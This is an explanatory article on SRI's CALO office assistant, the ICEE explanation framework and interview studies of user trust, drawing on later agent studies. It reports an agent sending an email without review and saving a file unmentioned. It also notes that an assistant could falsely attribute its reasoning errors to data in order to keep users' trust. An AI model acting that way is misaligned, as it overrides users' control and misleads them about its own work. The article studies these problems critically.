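# Explaining a learning assistant's actions to its users: the CALO trust study and the ICEE explanation framework

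## CALO and the problem of trusting an assistant that learns

CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was an experimental software assistant for office workers. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, led its development from 2003, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. CALO could arrange meetings, help with email and documents, and carry out multi-step tasks such as buying equipment. It could also learn new ways of doing these tasks from its user. Within the project, a small group at Stanford University and SRI studied what would make users willing to depend on such an assistant. They interviewed people who had worked with CALO and built a system called ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment), which answered users' questions about what CALO was doing and why.

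### What DARPA wanted

CALO was one of two projects in a DARPA program called PAL. When DARPA (2003) announced the contracts in July of that year, PAL stood for Perceptive Assistant that Learns and CALO for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes. Both full names later changed, with PAL becoming the Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI took "CALO" from the Latin *calonis*, which DARPA translated as "soldier's assistant". For CALO, SRI received $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract and brought in 20 subcontractors, including Stanford, MIT and Boeing. Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for the other project, RADAR, an assistant for busy managers. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short retrospective, the program cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI drew on the work to create Siri, which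 became a separate company in 2007 and which Apple bought in 2010.

DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* describes the program's mission as producing systems that could reason, learn from experience, take instructions, explain what they were doing, reflect on their experience and cope with surprises. DARPA considered existing software brittle because programmers had to foresee every contingency, and the program failed when they missed one. A military command center needed hundreds of staff to support a handful of decision-makers, and DARPA hoped that assistants that learned might make the center smaller and easier to move.

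So explanation was on DARPA's list from the start, as were trust, privacy and security. DARPA planned to check the last three by having the project's own researchers use the software while they built it.

By 2006, users could delegate a fair range of office work to CALO, which worked largely on its own but asked them for missing information and important decisions. It proposed meeting times and learned users' preferences from the ones they picked. It planned visits, filed expense claims, registered people for conferences and ordered equipment. Other parts of CALO followed the discussion in meetings and organized the information on the user's computer. Users could also change how CALO did a job by typing a short instruction, such as to pay a registration fee by credit card if it was under $500. CALO identified which stored procedure the instruction affected and asked the user to confirm the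 change.

In the 2006 version of CALO, calendar changes and emails were real, but purchases and conference registrations were simulated. If a user let CALO buy the wrong laptop, no laptop was actually bought.

### How the assistant decided what to do

CALO carried out tasks using a BDI agent, a program organized around beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms refer to stored data, and using them doesn't imply that the program has a mind.

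In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use air traffic control to explain why a program might need beliefs, desires and intentions. A system that sequences landings can't sense everything at once, so it has to store its latest information about aircraft and wind as beliefs, some of which may be wrong. It also needs desires, which represent what it should achieve. There may be many of these, and they may not all be compatible. For example, the system may be unable to land two particular planes at their assigned times and also keep the runway as busy as possible.

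The system selects a course of action based on its beliefs and desires. Recalculating the best choice after every step takes time, and the wind may shift before the calculation finishes, but if the system follows its first choice to the end regardless, it fails when the wind shifts. Rao and Georgeff propose that the system also store the chosen course of action, called an intention, and reconsider it only when something significant has changed. The intention comes with a termination condition, under which the agent gives up the commitment. Designers can set this condition in different ways. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, while a "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change.

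McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (2007), the main paper on ICEE, illustrate all this with an office errand. A user wants a laptop and gives CALO a specification. CALO has a procedure, a stored recipe for the task, with three subtasks:

1. GetQuotes: obtain three quotes from three different sources.
2. GetApproval: get a representative of the approving organization to sign a particular form.
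3. SendOrderToPurchasing: send a requisition form to the purchasing department.

Each subtask normally has to finish before the next can start. GetApproval cannot start until the third quote has arrived, and no order is sent until somebody has signed the form.

Suppose two quotes have arrived and the third vendor has not replied. CALO's desire is for the user to have a laptop, its beliefs include the two quotes, and its intentions are the whole purchase and, within it, GetQuotes. A user who checks on CALO now sees an assistant that has apparently done nothing for two days. CALO has a good reason for the delay, but the user can't see it because it consists of a stored goal, a stored procedure and a condition that has not yet been met.

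SPARK, the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit, stored and ran CALO's procedures. BDI systems of this type can nest tasks, run steps in sequence or in parallel, branch on conditions and choose between several applicable procedures. Morley and Myers (2004), in *The SPARK Agent Framework*, describe two features that later mattered for explanation. They gave SPARK a precise formal semantics, so that other software could check its procedures, repair them or even compose new ones, and introspection, the ability to answer queries about its own state. ICEE relied heavily on introspection, because without it an explainer would have had to guess which procedure had led to the current intention.

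### Why learning makes trust harder

If a purchasing program runs the same three steps every time, a user who has watched it buy five laptops correctly has some reason to let it buy the sixth unsupervised. McGuinness and colleagues point out that trust in any system usually grows this way, through good experiences over a long period, and that an agent that keeps changing complicates the process.

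After the fifth laptop, the user might tell CALO to always get two approvals when the price is above $2,500. That would change the GetApproval subtask, so the five earlier purchases would be weak evidence about whether CALO will wait for the second approval, whether it understood the rule as the user meant it, and whether the change has affected other purchases the user wasn't thinking of.

In that case the user at least knows that something has changed, because they asked for it. But users did not always know this. SPARK's library contained both procedures that people had written and procedures that CALO had learned, partly or entirely, and a user watching one run had no obvious way to tell which kind it was. The difference matters because a procedure written by a colleague in purchasing may be out of date, while one that CALO learned may be based on too few examples or on a single unusual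 one.

CALO was also hard to follow because so many groups contributed to it. McGuinness and colleagues count 22 organizations whose work went into the system. It drew on hand-built and automatically generated knowledge, and its reasoning combined task execution, logical deduction and learning. A single recommendation could depend on pieces from several groups. This problem is separate from learning, since a program that never learned anything would also be hard to follow if 22 groups had assembled it. But learning makes it worse, because the system keeps changing before anyone can get used to it.

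Learning may also increase trust. Users may best understand the procedures they taught CALO themselves, and an assistant that has learned their preferences should make fewer annoying choices. Whether learning lowers trust on balance is therefore an empirical question. McGuinness and colleagues base their argument on the nature of the system and early interviews with ten users; they did not compare CALO with a version that could not learn.

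### Trust, reliance and the parts of an explanation

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on the assistant. In the laptop case, one can break that willingness down into three parts:

- **Expectancy.** The user expects some particular behavior, for example that CALO will collect three genuine quotes.
- **Belief.** The user believes that this expectation is true.
- **Willingness to be vulnerable.** The user is prepared to act on the belief where a mistake would do harm, for example by letting the order go out without phoning the vendors.

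All three are facts about the user, and none requires CALO to be good at buying laptops. An assistant that talked its user into accepting a bad purchase would therefore have increased trust in this sense. A builder should want calibrated trust, which is high where the assistant is right and low where it is wrong.

Reliance is what the user does with a result, such as accepting the quotes or checking them. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Someone in a hurry may accept a result without trusting it, and someone who trusts it completely may still check it because company rules require it. Asking people about their trust is therefore not enough to establish how they will behave.

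An assistant's transparency is how much its user can see of what it is doing and why. Provenance is where a piece of information or a procedure came from, along with facts about that source. Examples are which vendor's page supplied a price and when, or who taught CALO the rule about two approvals. A justification is a formal, proof-like record of why the assistant is performing a task. An explanation is the part of the justification that the system selects and puts into words for a user.

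The last two are easy to confuse, and ICEE's design depends on distinguishing them. The justification for GetApproval links the subtask to the goal of buying a laptop, the conditions that allowed it to start and the conditions that would end it. A user who asks why CALO is doing GetApproval may only want to know that it is one step in buying the laptop. McGuinness and colleagues wanted explanations to leave out details that don't affect the user's understanding or decision to trust. This is sensible, but it means the system must decide which details matter. An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the action, but a short, faithful explanation can still omit the fact that would have changed the user's mind.

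### Who did the work, and in what order

Four people wrote most of the ICEE papers. Deborah McGuinness worked at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory and later at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. That is why Rensselaer's *Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO)* page describes the institute as leading the project's explanation efforts. Michael Wolverton was at SRI, Alyssa Glass was at Stanford and SRI, and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva was at Stanford and the University of Texas at El Paso.

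In 2005, McGuinness, Pinheiro da Silva and Wolverton wrote a technical report with a plan for explaining task execution in CALO. They listed types of questions a user might ask an assistant and strategies for answering them. In 2006, Glass and McGuinness specified the introspective predicates, the queries SPARK would have to answer about its own procedures, past steps and future steps before anyone could explain its behavior.

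The group presented its main ICEE paper at a symposium in spring 2007 and an updated version at the FLAIRS conference in Florida that May. *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) covered the question types separately. The following January, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) published the full interview study, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, which identified eight themes that affected users' trust. *Trustable Task Processing Systems* (Glass, McGuinness and colleagues, 2008), a journal article published that August, covered both the study and the software. In her Stanford doctoral thesis, *Explanation of adaptive systems*, Glass (2011) described ICEE as a single framework for explaining deduction, task processing and machine learning, and asked how explanations might improve the learning itself.

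The order of events affects how the results should be interpreted. McGuinness and colleagues reported in 2007 that they began by listing and classifying explanations, and that the first interview results then helped to motivate and refine the list. ICEE started with a limited number of strategies, and users' answers determined which came first. The abstract of the August 2008 article instead presents the explanation work as motivated by the trust study, which suggests that the researchers interviewed users, found out what they lacked and then built it.

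The interviews are reasonable evidence about which questions CALO's users most wanted to ask, but weaker evidence that those users needed explanation more than, say, fewer errors or an easy way to undo a purchase, because the interviewers had been planning an explanation system since 2005. Nothing is wrong with designing a system this way, and DARPA had asked for explanation. Glass and colleagues concluded that explanation could address the majority of the concerns users raised.

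## Interviewing users to find out why they distrust the assistant

Glass and colleagues interviewed fourteen SRI employees who had just finished working with CALO. Ten had used it for about two weeks and four for about a day. All were taking part in a larger test of how well CALO learned, and the trust researchers added their interviews to it. This gave the researchers access to people who had used a learning assistant long enough to become annoyed with it, and such people were hard to find at the time.

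It also tied the interviews to a test with a different purpose. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes how the project evaluated PTIME, CALO's calendar manager. The experiments measured how much learning improved PTIME's performance, in a controlled environment that substituted for a period of real use. In retrospect, the PTIME team thought CALO's evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable, which the fourteen participants had views on.

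### How the researchers ran the interviews

McGuinness and colleagues, who reported on the first ten interviews, say the researchers wanted to find out which factors users believed influenced their trust in a complex agent, and which types of question, if any, users would want to ask it. Interviewers can collect people's theories about their own trust this way, but those theories alone don't show whether changing one of the factors would change what people do.

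Each interview followed a fixed script of 40 questions, 11 answered with a rating and 29 in the participant's own words. The questions dealt with failure, surprise, confusion, question-answering and trust. Questions about failure, surprise and confusion are useful because people tend to answer them with a particular occasion, such as a meeting that CALO put on the wrong day. A developer can look into an incident like that, but can do little with a general answer like "I don't really trust it".

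The first ten participants varied widely in age, background and previous experience with CALO. They knew before they started that they would be interviewed about trust and understanding. Someone who expects that interview for two weeks will probably notice opaque behavior that a busy user would overlook.

Glass and colleagues then dropped the topics that only a few participants had raised. Eight themes remained: poor usability, being ignored, context-sensitive questions, the amount of feedback, transparency, provenance, mismatched expectations, and autonomy combined with verification.

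Dropping rare topics is a reasonable way to find the common complaints, but with so few participants it can easily miss something important. Suppose one user in ten has a serious worry about who else can read their calendar. In a random group of 14, the chance that two people or fewer raise it is about 84%, so the analysis would most likely leave it out. The eight themes therefore show what bothered many participants, and a builder shouldn't treat them as a complete list of reasons for distrust.

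After the first ten interviews, the team had reported two key factors, transparency and provenance. Both were also in the longer list a year later, but the later study included the same ten people, so it isn't a replication.

### Problems with everyday use

CALO was a research prototype. It was slow, it crashed, and participants found it hard to use. These problems explain some of their distrust, since few people would let a program make a purchase if it might crash halfway through.

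Participants also felt that CALO ignored them. PTIME could give this impression even though it used everything the user typed. If a user asked for a meeting next Tuesday afternoon with two colleagues, PTIME translated the request into soft constraints, which are conditions it tried to meet but could relax. If no schedule met all of them, it could relax any part of the request, including the time, place and people. It could also move existing meetings. It then typically displayed ten candidate schedules, mixing the best ones with others included for variety.

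A user who asked for Tuesday and saw Wednesday on the list couldn't easily tell whether PTIME had misread the request, found Tuesday impossible or was just offering an alternative. Users also trained PTIME indirectly, by picking one option over the others, and didn't necessarily see any response. These features may have caused the complaints in the interviews, though that is a guess. If they did, one line saying that Tuesday afternoon doesn't work for one of the colleagues would fix the problem.

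Users complained that CALO gave too little feedback in some places and too much in others. Users of recent agents have the same two problems. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students carry out everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Eight students were surprised to find that when OpenClaw planned a schedule for them, it also saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied 31 people who thought aloud while using two AI agents. It identified five barriers, including communication overload, which it links partly to the agents' step-by-step logs.

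A builder can't solve this by choosing a medium amount of feedback. The students were surprised because the feedback left out one fact, that a new file existed, and they might well have missed it in a log of every step.

### What users could not see

Transparency was the theme with the strongest support. All fourteen participants named it as a major factor in CALO's usability, and 71% named it first. McGuinness and colleagues report that, in the first ten interviews, users mistrusted CALO's results when its reasoning wasn't apparent. They often checked even results that looked reasonable, because they feared that CALO had relied on a single anecdote or on inappropriate information. Most were wary of the system's opacity, regardless of their technical background or familiarity with CALO.

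The last point makes it less likely that people distrusted CALO only because they were new to this kind of software. Even an expert on one of its components might have been almost as confused as anyone else by an answer that came from a different component.

The figure of 71% looks more precise than it is. It means 10 people out of 14. A Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample, shows how much room that leaves. With p for the observed share, n for the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the calculation is:

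- center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.714 + 0.137) / 1.274 = 0.668
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.1396 / 1.274 = 0.215

The interval runs from about 45% to about 88%. That would be the plausible range for the share of a large population who would name transparency first, if these 14 users had been drawn from it at random. The interval for the unanimous answer, 14 out of 14, is narrower and starts at about 78%.

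Both intervals account only for random sampling error, but the participants weren't randomly sampled. All fourteen worked for SRI and were taking part in a test of an SRI-led system. A wider interval wouldn't correct for that, because SRI staff may differ from other office workers in some consistent way.

Many of the first ten users also said they didn't know whether to trust a result because they didn't know its provenance, meaning the source information CALO had used. They said that if they knew the provenance, they could trust results with little or no further checking.

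Showing sources could save users some checking, but they might also skip checks they still need. If CALO shows that a laptop price came from the vendor's own page this morning, the user has a good reason to skip a phone call to confirm it. But the source only supports the price, and CALO may still have looked up the wrong model. A user who stops checking after seeing a reputable source would miss that. The interviews can't show whether people would check less, or whether they would skip only the checks they no longer needed, because participants were predicting how they would use a feature they had asked for but hadn't yet tried.

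Mismatched expectations also caused trouble. When an assistant's makers say that it learns, users guess what it has learned and how quickly, and they have little except its mistakes to correct those guesses. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* describes a similar problem, which it calls mental-model misalignment and connects with agents' hidden plans and boundaries. It also reports that some people assumed too soon that they could trust the agent, including with credentials and real-world actions, whereas CALO's participants were mostly too wary to make that mistake. Builders whose interviews start from distrust may learn little about users who trust an assistant too soon.

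### Blaming the reasoning for an error in the data

One wrong answer could erode a participant's trust in CALO. According to Glass and colleagues, this was because participants took the error as a sign of a deep fault in CALO's reasoning, although many of the errors came from the data and were easy to fix.

Suppose CALO has collected 20 laptop quotes, and the user notices that one price is $300 too low. CALO may have copied the price from an outdated list, in which case somebody needs to correct the list, but the quotes from other vendors are unaffected. Or CALO may have a faulty procedure for matching specifications to models, which would put all 20 quotes in doubt. The user sees the same wrong price either way, and if they wrongly blame the procedure, they will distrust all 20 quotes because of one outdated price.

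Assuming the worse cause is a sensible precaution when users can't see which one applies, so their suspicion of CALO wasn't necessarily unfair. "Easy to fix" also describes the error from a developer's point of view, since a user who doesn't know that there is a price list can't fix anything. To say how far off users' suspicion was, one would need to know what share of CALO's wrong answers came from bad data, and "many errors" doesn't give that share.

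Learning also makes it harder to separate bad data from bad procedures. If CALO learns a purchasing rule from an example that contains a wrong price, the bad data produces a bad rule, and correcting the price afterwards won't necessarily correct the rule.

Later research on chatbots suggests that people do look for causes, and that their guesses depend on the kind of mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) breaks down users' reactions to three kinds of chatbot error. In about 11% of reactions to factual errors, users blamed missing or outdated knowledge, and in about 12% they blamed their own input. With biased answers, they blamed the programming in about 12% of reactions and the training data in 9%. Outright distrust was roughly twice as common after hallucinations, where the chatbot had made something up, as after factual errors (18% against 9%). Users who blamed missing or outdated knowledge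 were making the charitable guess that CALO's users tended not to make.

An assistant can also influence the guess. In the experiment behind *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot corrected its own error. Participants then attributed the error, which they might otherwise have seen as incompetence, to a good-faith mistake from incomplete information. They also took the correction as evidence that the chatbot learned and updated its knowledge. Some of them still trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error.

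The CALO researchers were probably right that an error reduces trust less when users think it came from incomplete data. But this effect doesn't depend on the explanation being true, so a builder could keep users' trust by having the assistant attribute every error to its data, including errors in its reasoning. If the aim is calibrated trust, the assistant needs a record of what actually went wrong, and some of its explanations should lower the user's opinion of it.

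### Trust only with a way to check

Some participants said they would trust CALO 25% to 60% of the time, but only if they could check its work and override it.

The numbers are misleading without that condition. Trust in the relevant sense includes a willingness to be vulnerable, and someone who can inspect and reverse every result risks very little, so these participants were closer to giving CALO a trial than to trusting it.

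A trial period can still be useful. Suppose collecting laptop quotes by hand takes 40 minutes and checking CALO's quotes takes 5. If CALO is right only half the time, and the user has to start from scratch whenever it fails, delegating takes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 minutes. If checking takes 25 minutes, delegating takes an average of 45, which is longer than doing the work by hand. On these assumptions, making results quicker to check can save as much time as making them right more often, so explanations that speed up checking can help even where trust stays low.

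People use language models in a similar way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, reports that they often verified outputs that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking.

Checking an action afterwards doesn't help once it has changed something outside the computer. CALO's participants resisted letting it take such actions, including making purchases. CALO only simulated purchases in 2006, so they may not have experienced the situation they were describing. The participants were saying what they would allow, so later evidence from agents that do act is especially useful.

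Pochampally and colleagues designed their study to examine this. Each of the 20 students did five tasks with OpenClaw and rated it after each one, on scales from 1 to 5. The email task was the only one in which OpenClaw did something that another person would see and the student couldn't undo.

| Task | How successful it was | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
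| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' wish for OpenClaw to ask first was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. All 20 commented that it had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

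Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students appear to lose trust more when an action is both irreversible and visible to outsiders than when the stakes are high, since the assignment check had the highest stakes but scored much like the easy tasks. They admit that the design can't separate these factors. In the assignment check, OpenClaw only recommended a file and the student made the decision, so the comparison is partly between advising and acting. The email also got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, and poorer work could explain some of the drop in trust. It's a less convincing explanation for the jump in approval ratings, because most students thought the email's text was adequate or good and still wanted to see it before it went out.

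This matches what CALO's users said almost two decades earlier about a very different kind of program. After finishing all the tasks, however, the students agreed more strongly that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60) than that they wanted more visibility into the agent's reasoning and plans (4.00). When they chose safeguards, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Even a perfect explanation of why the email went out would have come too late to stop it. A preview is also a kind of explanation, but its value depends on the user seeing it before the action and being able to say no.

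### What fourteen interviews can support

Several of the participants had built parts of CALO, which could have biased the results in either direction. Builders might distrust the system more because they know about shortcuts that an outsider would never suspect, or they might recognize their own component at work and forgive it. They were also likely to know that DARPA wanted CALO to explain itself, so when they said that transparency matters, they may partly have been repeating the project's own language.

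Users may also have wanted some of these explanations because the prototype worked poorly. Someone who has watched a slow program do nothing for five minutes wants to know what it is doing, but might never have asked if the program had been faster.

Glass and colleagues answer this by treating usability as a separate theme, so complaints about slowness and crashes don't count as complaints about transparency. They also argue that explanation matters most where no earlier trust exists, as with a new assistant that has no record of good work.

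The first part of the reply is weaker than it seems because sorting complaints under separate headings doesn't separate their causes. A person who complains about a crash in one answer may ask for transparency in the next because of the same crash. All fourteen participants also connected transparency with usability by naming it as a factor. The researchers would have needed to compare the prototype with a more reliable one to find out how much of the demand for transparency came from the prototype's poor quality.

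The second part is more persuasive, and a later study gives it some indirect support. In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied intelligent systems already in everyday use, whose mistakes had minor consequences. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that reading an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. Fourteen others kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

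This seems to contradict the CALO interviews, but both results could be right for their own kind of system. People who use a deployed system every day have usually seen it work many times and can ignore its bad suggestions, whereas CALO had no such history and was supposed to act on its own. It's also possible that people say they want explanations when an interviewer asks, but rarely want one while they are working. The two studies differ in the system, the stakes and the method, so we can't tell from them which is true.

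*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a way to record reliance as well as stated trust. Its hybrid interface lets users carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so the researchers can observe when users delegate. The interviewers of CALO's users had no such record, and a participant who claimed to trust CALO 25% of the time might have accepted nearly everything it produced.

Concerns that users raise unprompted can be compared with those they raise in interviews. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analyzed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. They used a language model to help code what each writer cared about and whether the agent had met or undermined it. The agent had met the user's concern in 68% of posts about how effectively it did its tasks, 35% of posts about the burden on the user's resources,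 and 11% of posts about exposure to risk. Across all six groups of values in the study, users were mostly dissatisfied when they described supervising the agent.

Reddit users who post about an AI agent aren't a random sample, and posts about risk are usually complaints. But no interviewer told these users that the topic was trust, and they still raised supervision as a problem. This makes it less likely that me-too answers and advance knowledge of the topic fully explain what CALO's participants said about checking and control.

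The posts also discuss the accounting of resources, a topic absent from CALO's eight themes. Of the 18 aspects of the agent that Ma and colleagues distinguished, it had the lowest satisfaction rate, 35%. OpenClaw's users had to think about usage limits and bills, but DARPA was paying for CALO, so its participants had no reason to bring up the cost of running it. The setting of the interviews therefore limited which reasons for distrust could come up.

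### Running the interviews again

A team repeating the study should start by finding people who had no part in building the assistant and letting them use it for their own work. Yorke-Smith learned from PTIME that evaluators need realistic use when a controlled environment can't reproduce what affects users' behavior, and that this takes a lot of extra development and will fail if people can't easily adopt the system. Berry, Conley and colleagues (2006) had already written in *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* that a real calendar assistant must, among other things, fit into the user's normal workflow, respect the user's authority and privacy, and cope with an open environment. The team should therefore fix the crashes before the interviews, or participants will spend much of their time talking about them.

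The assistant should make real purchases during the study, perhaps with a low spending limit. Losing $20 of the office budget to a wrong order can prompt participants to say things about the assistant's autonomy that they wouldn't say after a simulation.

A new study should also collect data during use, because after two weeks people remember the worst failure and the most recent one. The team could collect a short rating after each task, as Pochampally and colleagues did, and ask participants to keep a diary of the moments when they wanted an explanation. Trust also changes during use. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User trust in intelligent systems*, found that it rose and then returned to its starting level among people who received explanations, and fell among people who didn't. A single measurement at the end would have missed the changes in the first group. The four CALO participants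 who used the system for only a day could say even less about how their trust developed, and a new study should report on such people separately.

While participants work, the software should log which results they accept, check, change or reject. The interviewer can then ask about a particular case: "You approved this order without opening the quotes. Why?" Participants can still give their reasons, as in any interview, but the reasons are tied to something they did.

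To study how users explain errors, the team should deliberately introduce some into the assistant. One group could use a version with an outdated price and another a version with a faulty matching procedure, set up so that both give the same wrong quote. Participants would say what they thought had gone wrong and then decide whether to accept the next five results. If both groups become equally suspicious, the CALO researchers' account gains strong support. The team would have to tell participants afterwards what it had done, and keep the introduced errors out of real orders.

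The interviewers should also ask users to choose between an explanation and other improvements, such as a preview, an undo button or a tenth fewer errors. Users can say yes to "Would you like to know why CALO did this?" without giving anything up. Their choices would show which improvement they value most, and would partly answer the objection that the interviewers had an explanation system in mind from the start.

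Participants need to know roughly what they are agreeing to, but the team can describe the study as being about office assistants in general and leave the trust questions until the end. Two people should code the answers separately and report how often they agree. Pochampally and colleagues did this for the first five students, merged their lists of codes, and found no new codes after the twelfth student. Their final agreement was 91%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which corrects for agreement by chance. The team should also publish the topics that only one or two people raised, so that readers can decide whether to ignore them.

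Fourteen people are too few if the aim is to measure how common each theme is as well as to find the themes. Estimating a share of about 71% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 randomly chosen users. Few teams can run 80 long interviews, but they could interview 15 or 20 people to find the themes and then give the rest a short questionnaire.

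## Choosing the questions the assistant must answer

A developer can do little about the complaint "I don't understand what it's doing" until somebody turns it into a question. Supporting each question also takes work, because the assistant has to store the relevant facts and the developers have to write at least one way of presenting them. Glass and colleagues therefore asked CALO's users what they would want to ask. Participants first named their own questions, then rated types of question from an existing list.

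That order was sensible, because people who have just read nine types of question tend to repeat them when asked for their own ideas.

### What users wanted to ask

Participants volunteered 34 questions, and 16 of these were variants of just four:

- What are you doing now?
- Why did you do that?
- When will you be finished?
- What sources did you use?

The user who checks on a laptop order after two days and sees no progress would naturally ask these four questions. But an assistant that answered only these would have left 18 of the 34 questions unanswered.

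A common question can also require the developer to support several kinds of explanation. A user who asks "Why did you do that?" might mean a meeting scheduled for Wednesday instead of Tuesday, and the answer then depends on a colleague's calendar. The user might also mean an order placed with an expensive vendor, which the assistant would have to explain using prices and delivery dates.

The existing list, a taxonomy of users' doubts about ordinary software, came from Silveira and Barbosa's *Designing online help systems for reflective users*. They blame many poor help systems on a lack of connection between writing the help and designing the application. They propose building the help from the designers' own models of the program, so that users learn what the designers had in mind.

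CALO's users gave five of the nine question types an average rating of 3.0 or more out of 5. An average of 3.0 can mean that everyone found a type moderately useful, or that half the users badly wanted it and the other half didn't care. In the second case, a builder should support the type but keep it out of the way of people who won't use it.

The question about sources didn't fit the taxonomy at all. In a word processor, the user does the work and the program provides the tools, so the user's doubts are about the tools. Users have no reason to ask where the program got its information, because they typed it in. CALO looked up information and acted on it, so its users also had doubts about its sources, which there had been little reason to consider when the taxonomy was written. A team that had started from the taxonomy and skipped the open question could easily have missed provenance.

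### What a manual can answer

Some of the nine types don't need an explanation system. If someone who has never seen the user's computer could write the answer before the program ships, the answer belongs in the documentation. The table sorts the types by this test.

| Type | Typical question | What the answer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informative | What kinds of tasks can I do? | Documentation |
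| Descriptive | What does this do? | Documentation |
| Procedural | How do I do this? | Documentation |
| Choice | What can I do now? | The assistant's current state |
| Guidance | What should I do now? | The current state and the user's goal |
| Navigational | Where am I? | The current state |
| Interpretive | What is happening now, and why? | The current state and the steps that led to it |
| History | What have I already done? | A record of past steps |
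| Investigative | What did I miss? | A record of past steps, and sometimes documentation |

All four common volunteered questions fail the test because their answers depend on things a technical writer cannot know in advance, such as which vendor's page CALO will read or whether a quote will be late.

Learning also makes documentation less useful. A manual could correctly describe how CALO buys a laptop until the user teaches it to get two approvals for purchases above $2,500. After that, the answer to "What does this do?" is different for this user, and it is stored only in CALO's own procedures. For each question the documentation covers, a builder should therefore ask whether the assistant's learning can change the answer. The steps for creating a calendar entry by hand will probably stay the same, but the assistant has to explain any procedure it has learned.

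### Why the assistant should suggest questions

CALO's users had not thought of asking it questions like these. One likely reason is that people learn from years of using office software that a program can't explain its actions, so they restart it, look for a setting or ask a colleague. A question mark in the corner of the screen won't change that habit, because users expect it to open a manual.

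Users may also know too little to ask, especially those who most need an explanation. Someone who doesn't know that CALO has a procedure for purchases can't ask who wrote it.

ICEE responded by suggesting follow-up questions. McGuinness and colleagues give an example in which a user has asked why CALO is doing a subtask. Here are their suggested follow-ups, filled in for the laptop order:

- Why are you buying a laptop?
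- Why haven't you completed GetApproval yet?
- Why is GetApproval a subgoal of buying a laptop?
- When will you finish GetApproval?
- What sources did you use to do GetApproval?

The last two questions are similar to ones that users had volunteered. By seeing them, users also learn that CALO can estimate times and name its sources, which they might otherwise never find out.

Later evidence supports suggesting questions to users, even when they can type their own. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people question an automated planner in ordinary language. In one task, a parent must fit shopping, cooking dinner and a child's sports match into an afternoon and evening. During a pilot study, people without special training often struggled to formulate questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations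 less than the researchers had intended. The researchers then added a component that suggests relevant questions, and participants in the main study picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions.

That percentage is good evidence that people will use suggestions, but weaker evidence that these were the questions they most wanted answered. Clicking is easier than typing, and a user with only a vague doubt may settle for the suggestion closest to it.

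### The request types that ICEE supported

ICEE sorted users' questions into request types. McGuinness and colleagues name the types, and the examples here apply them to the laptop order.

| Request type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Why are you doing GetApproval? |
| Status | What are you doing now? |
| Execution history | What have you done so far on this order? |
| Future plans | What will you do after somebody signs the form? |
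| Task ordering | Why do you need the quotes before the approval? |
| Time | When did you start GetQuotes, and when will you finish? |
| Provenance | Who asked for this purchase, and where did the procedure come from? |

The types helped the software as well as users. The review *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that classifying requests helped ICEE choose a suitable method for answering each one, called an explanation strategy. If ICEE misclassified a question, it would look for the wrong facts.

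In their 2007 workshop paper on question types, McGuinness and colleagues observed that there had been relatively little work on listing and organizing the questions an explainer should handle. They proposed a categorization for systems that carry out tasks, with alternative strategies for each type. The alternatives are needed because people who use the same words may want to know different things. "Why are you doing GetApproval?" could have any of these answers:

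- **The task hierarchy.** CALO is trying to buy a laptop, and getting approval is one part of that.
- **The preconditions.** All three quotes have arrived, so GetApproval could start.
- **The termination conditions.** Nobody has signed the form yet, so GetApproval can't end.
- **The dependencies.** CALO can't send the order to purchasing until it has the signature.
- **The provenance.** The procedure that requires a signature came from the purchasing department.

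A new employee may want to hear about the hierarchy, while someone who has bought ten laptops probably wants to know why the form is still unsigned. ICEE chose one strategy based on the state of the system, past interactions and a simple model of the user, which in 2007 contained only preferences. If it chose badly, the user could in effect request a different strategy by selecting some of the suggested follow-up questions. This made a wrong guess easy to correct, provided the user recognized the better question.

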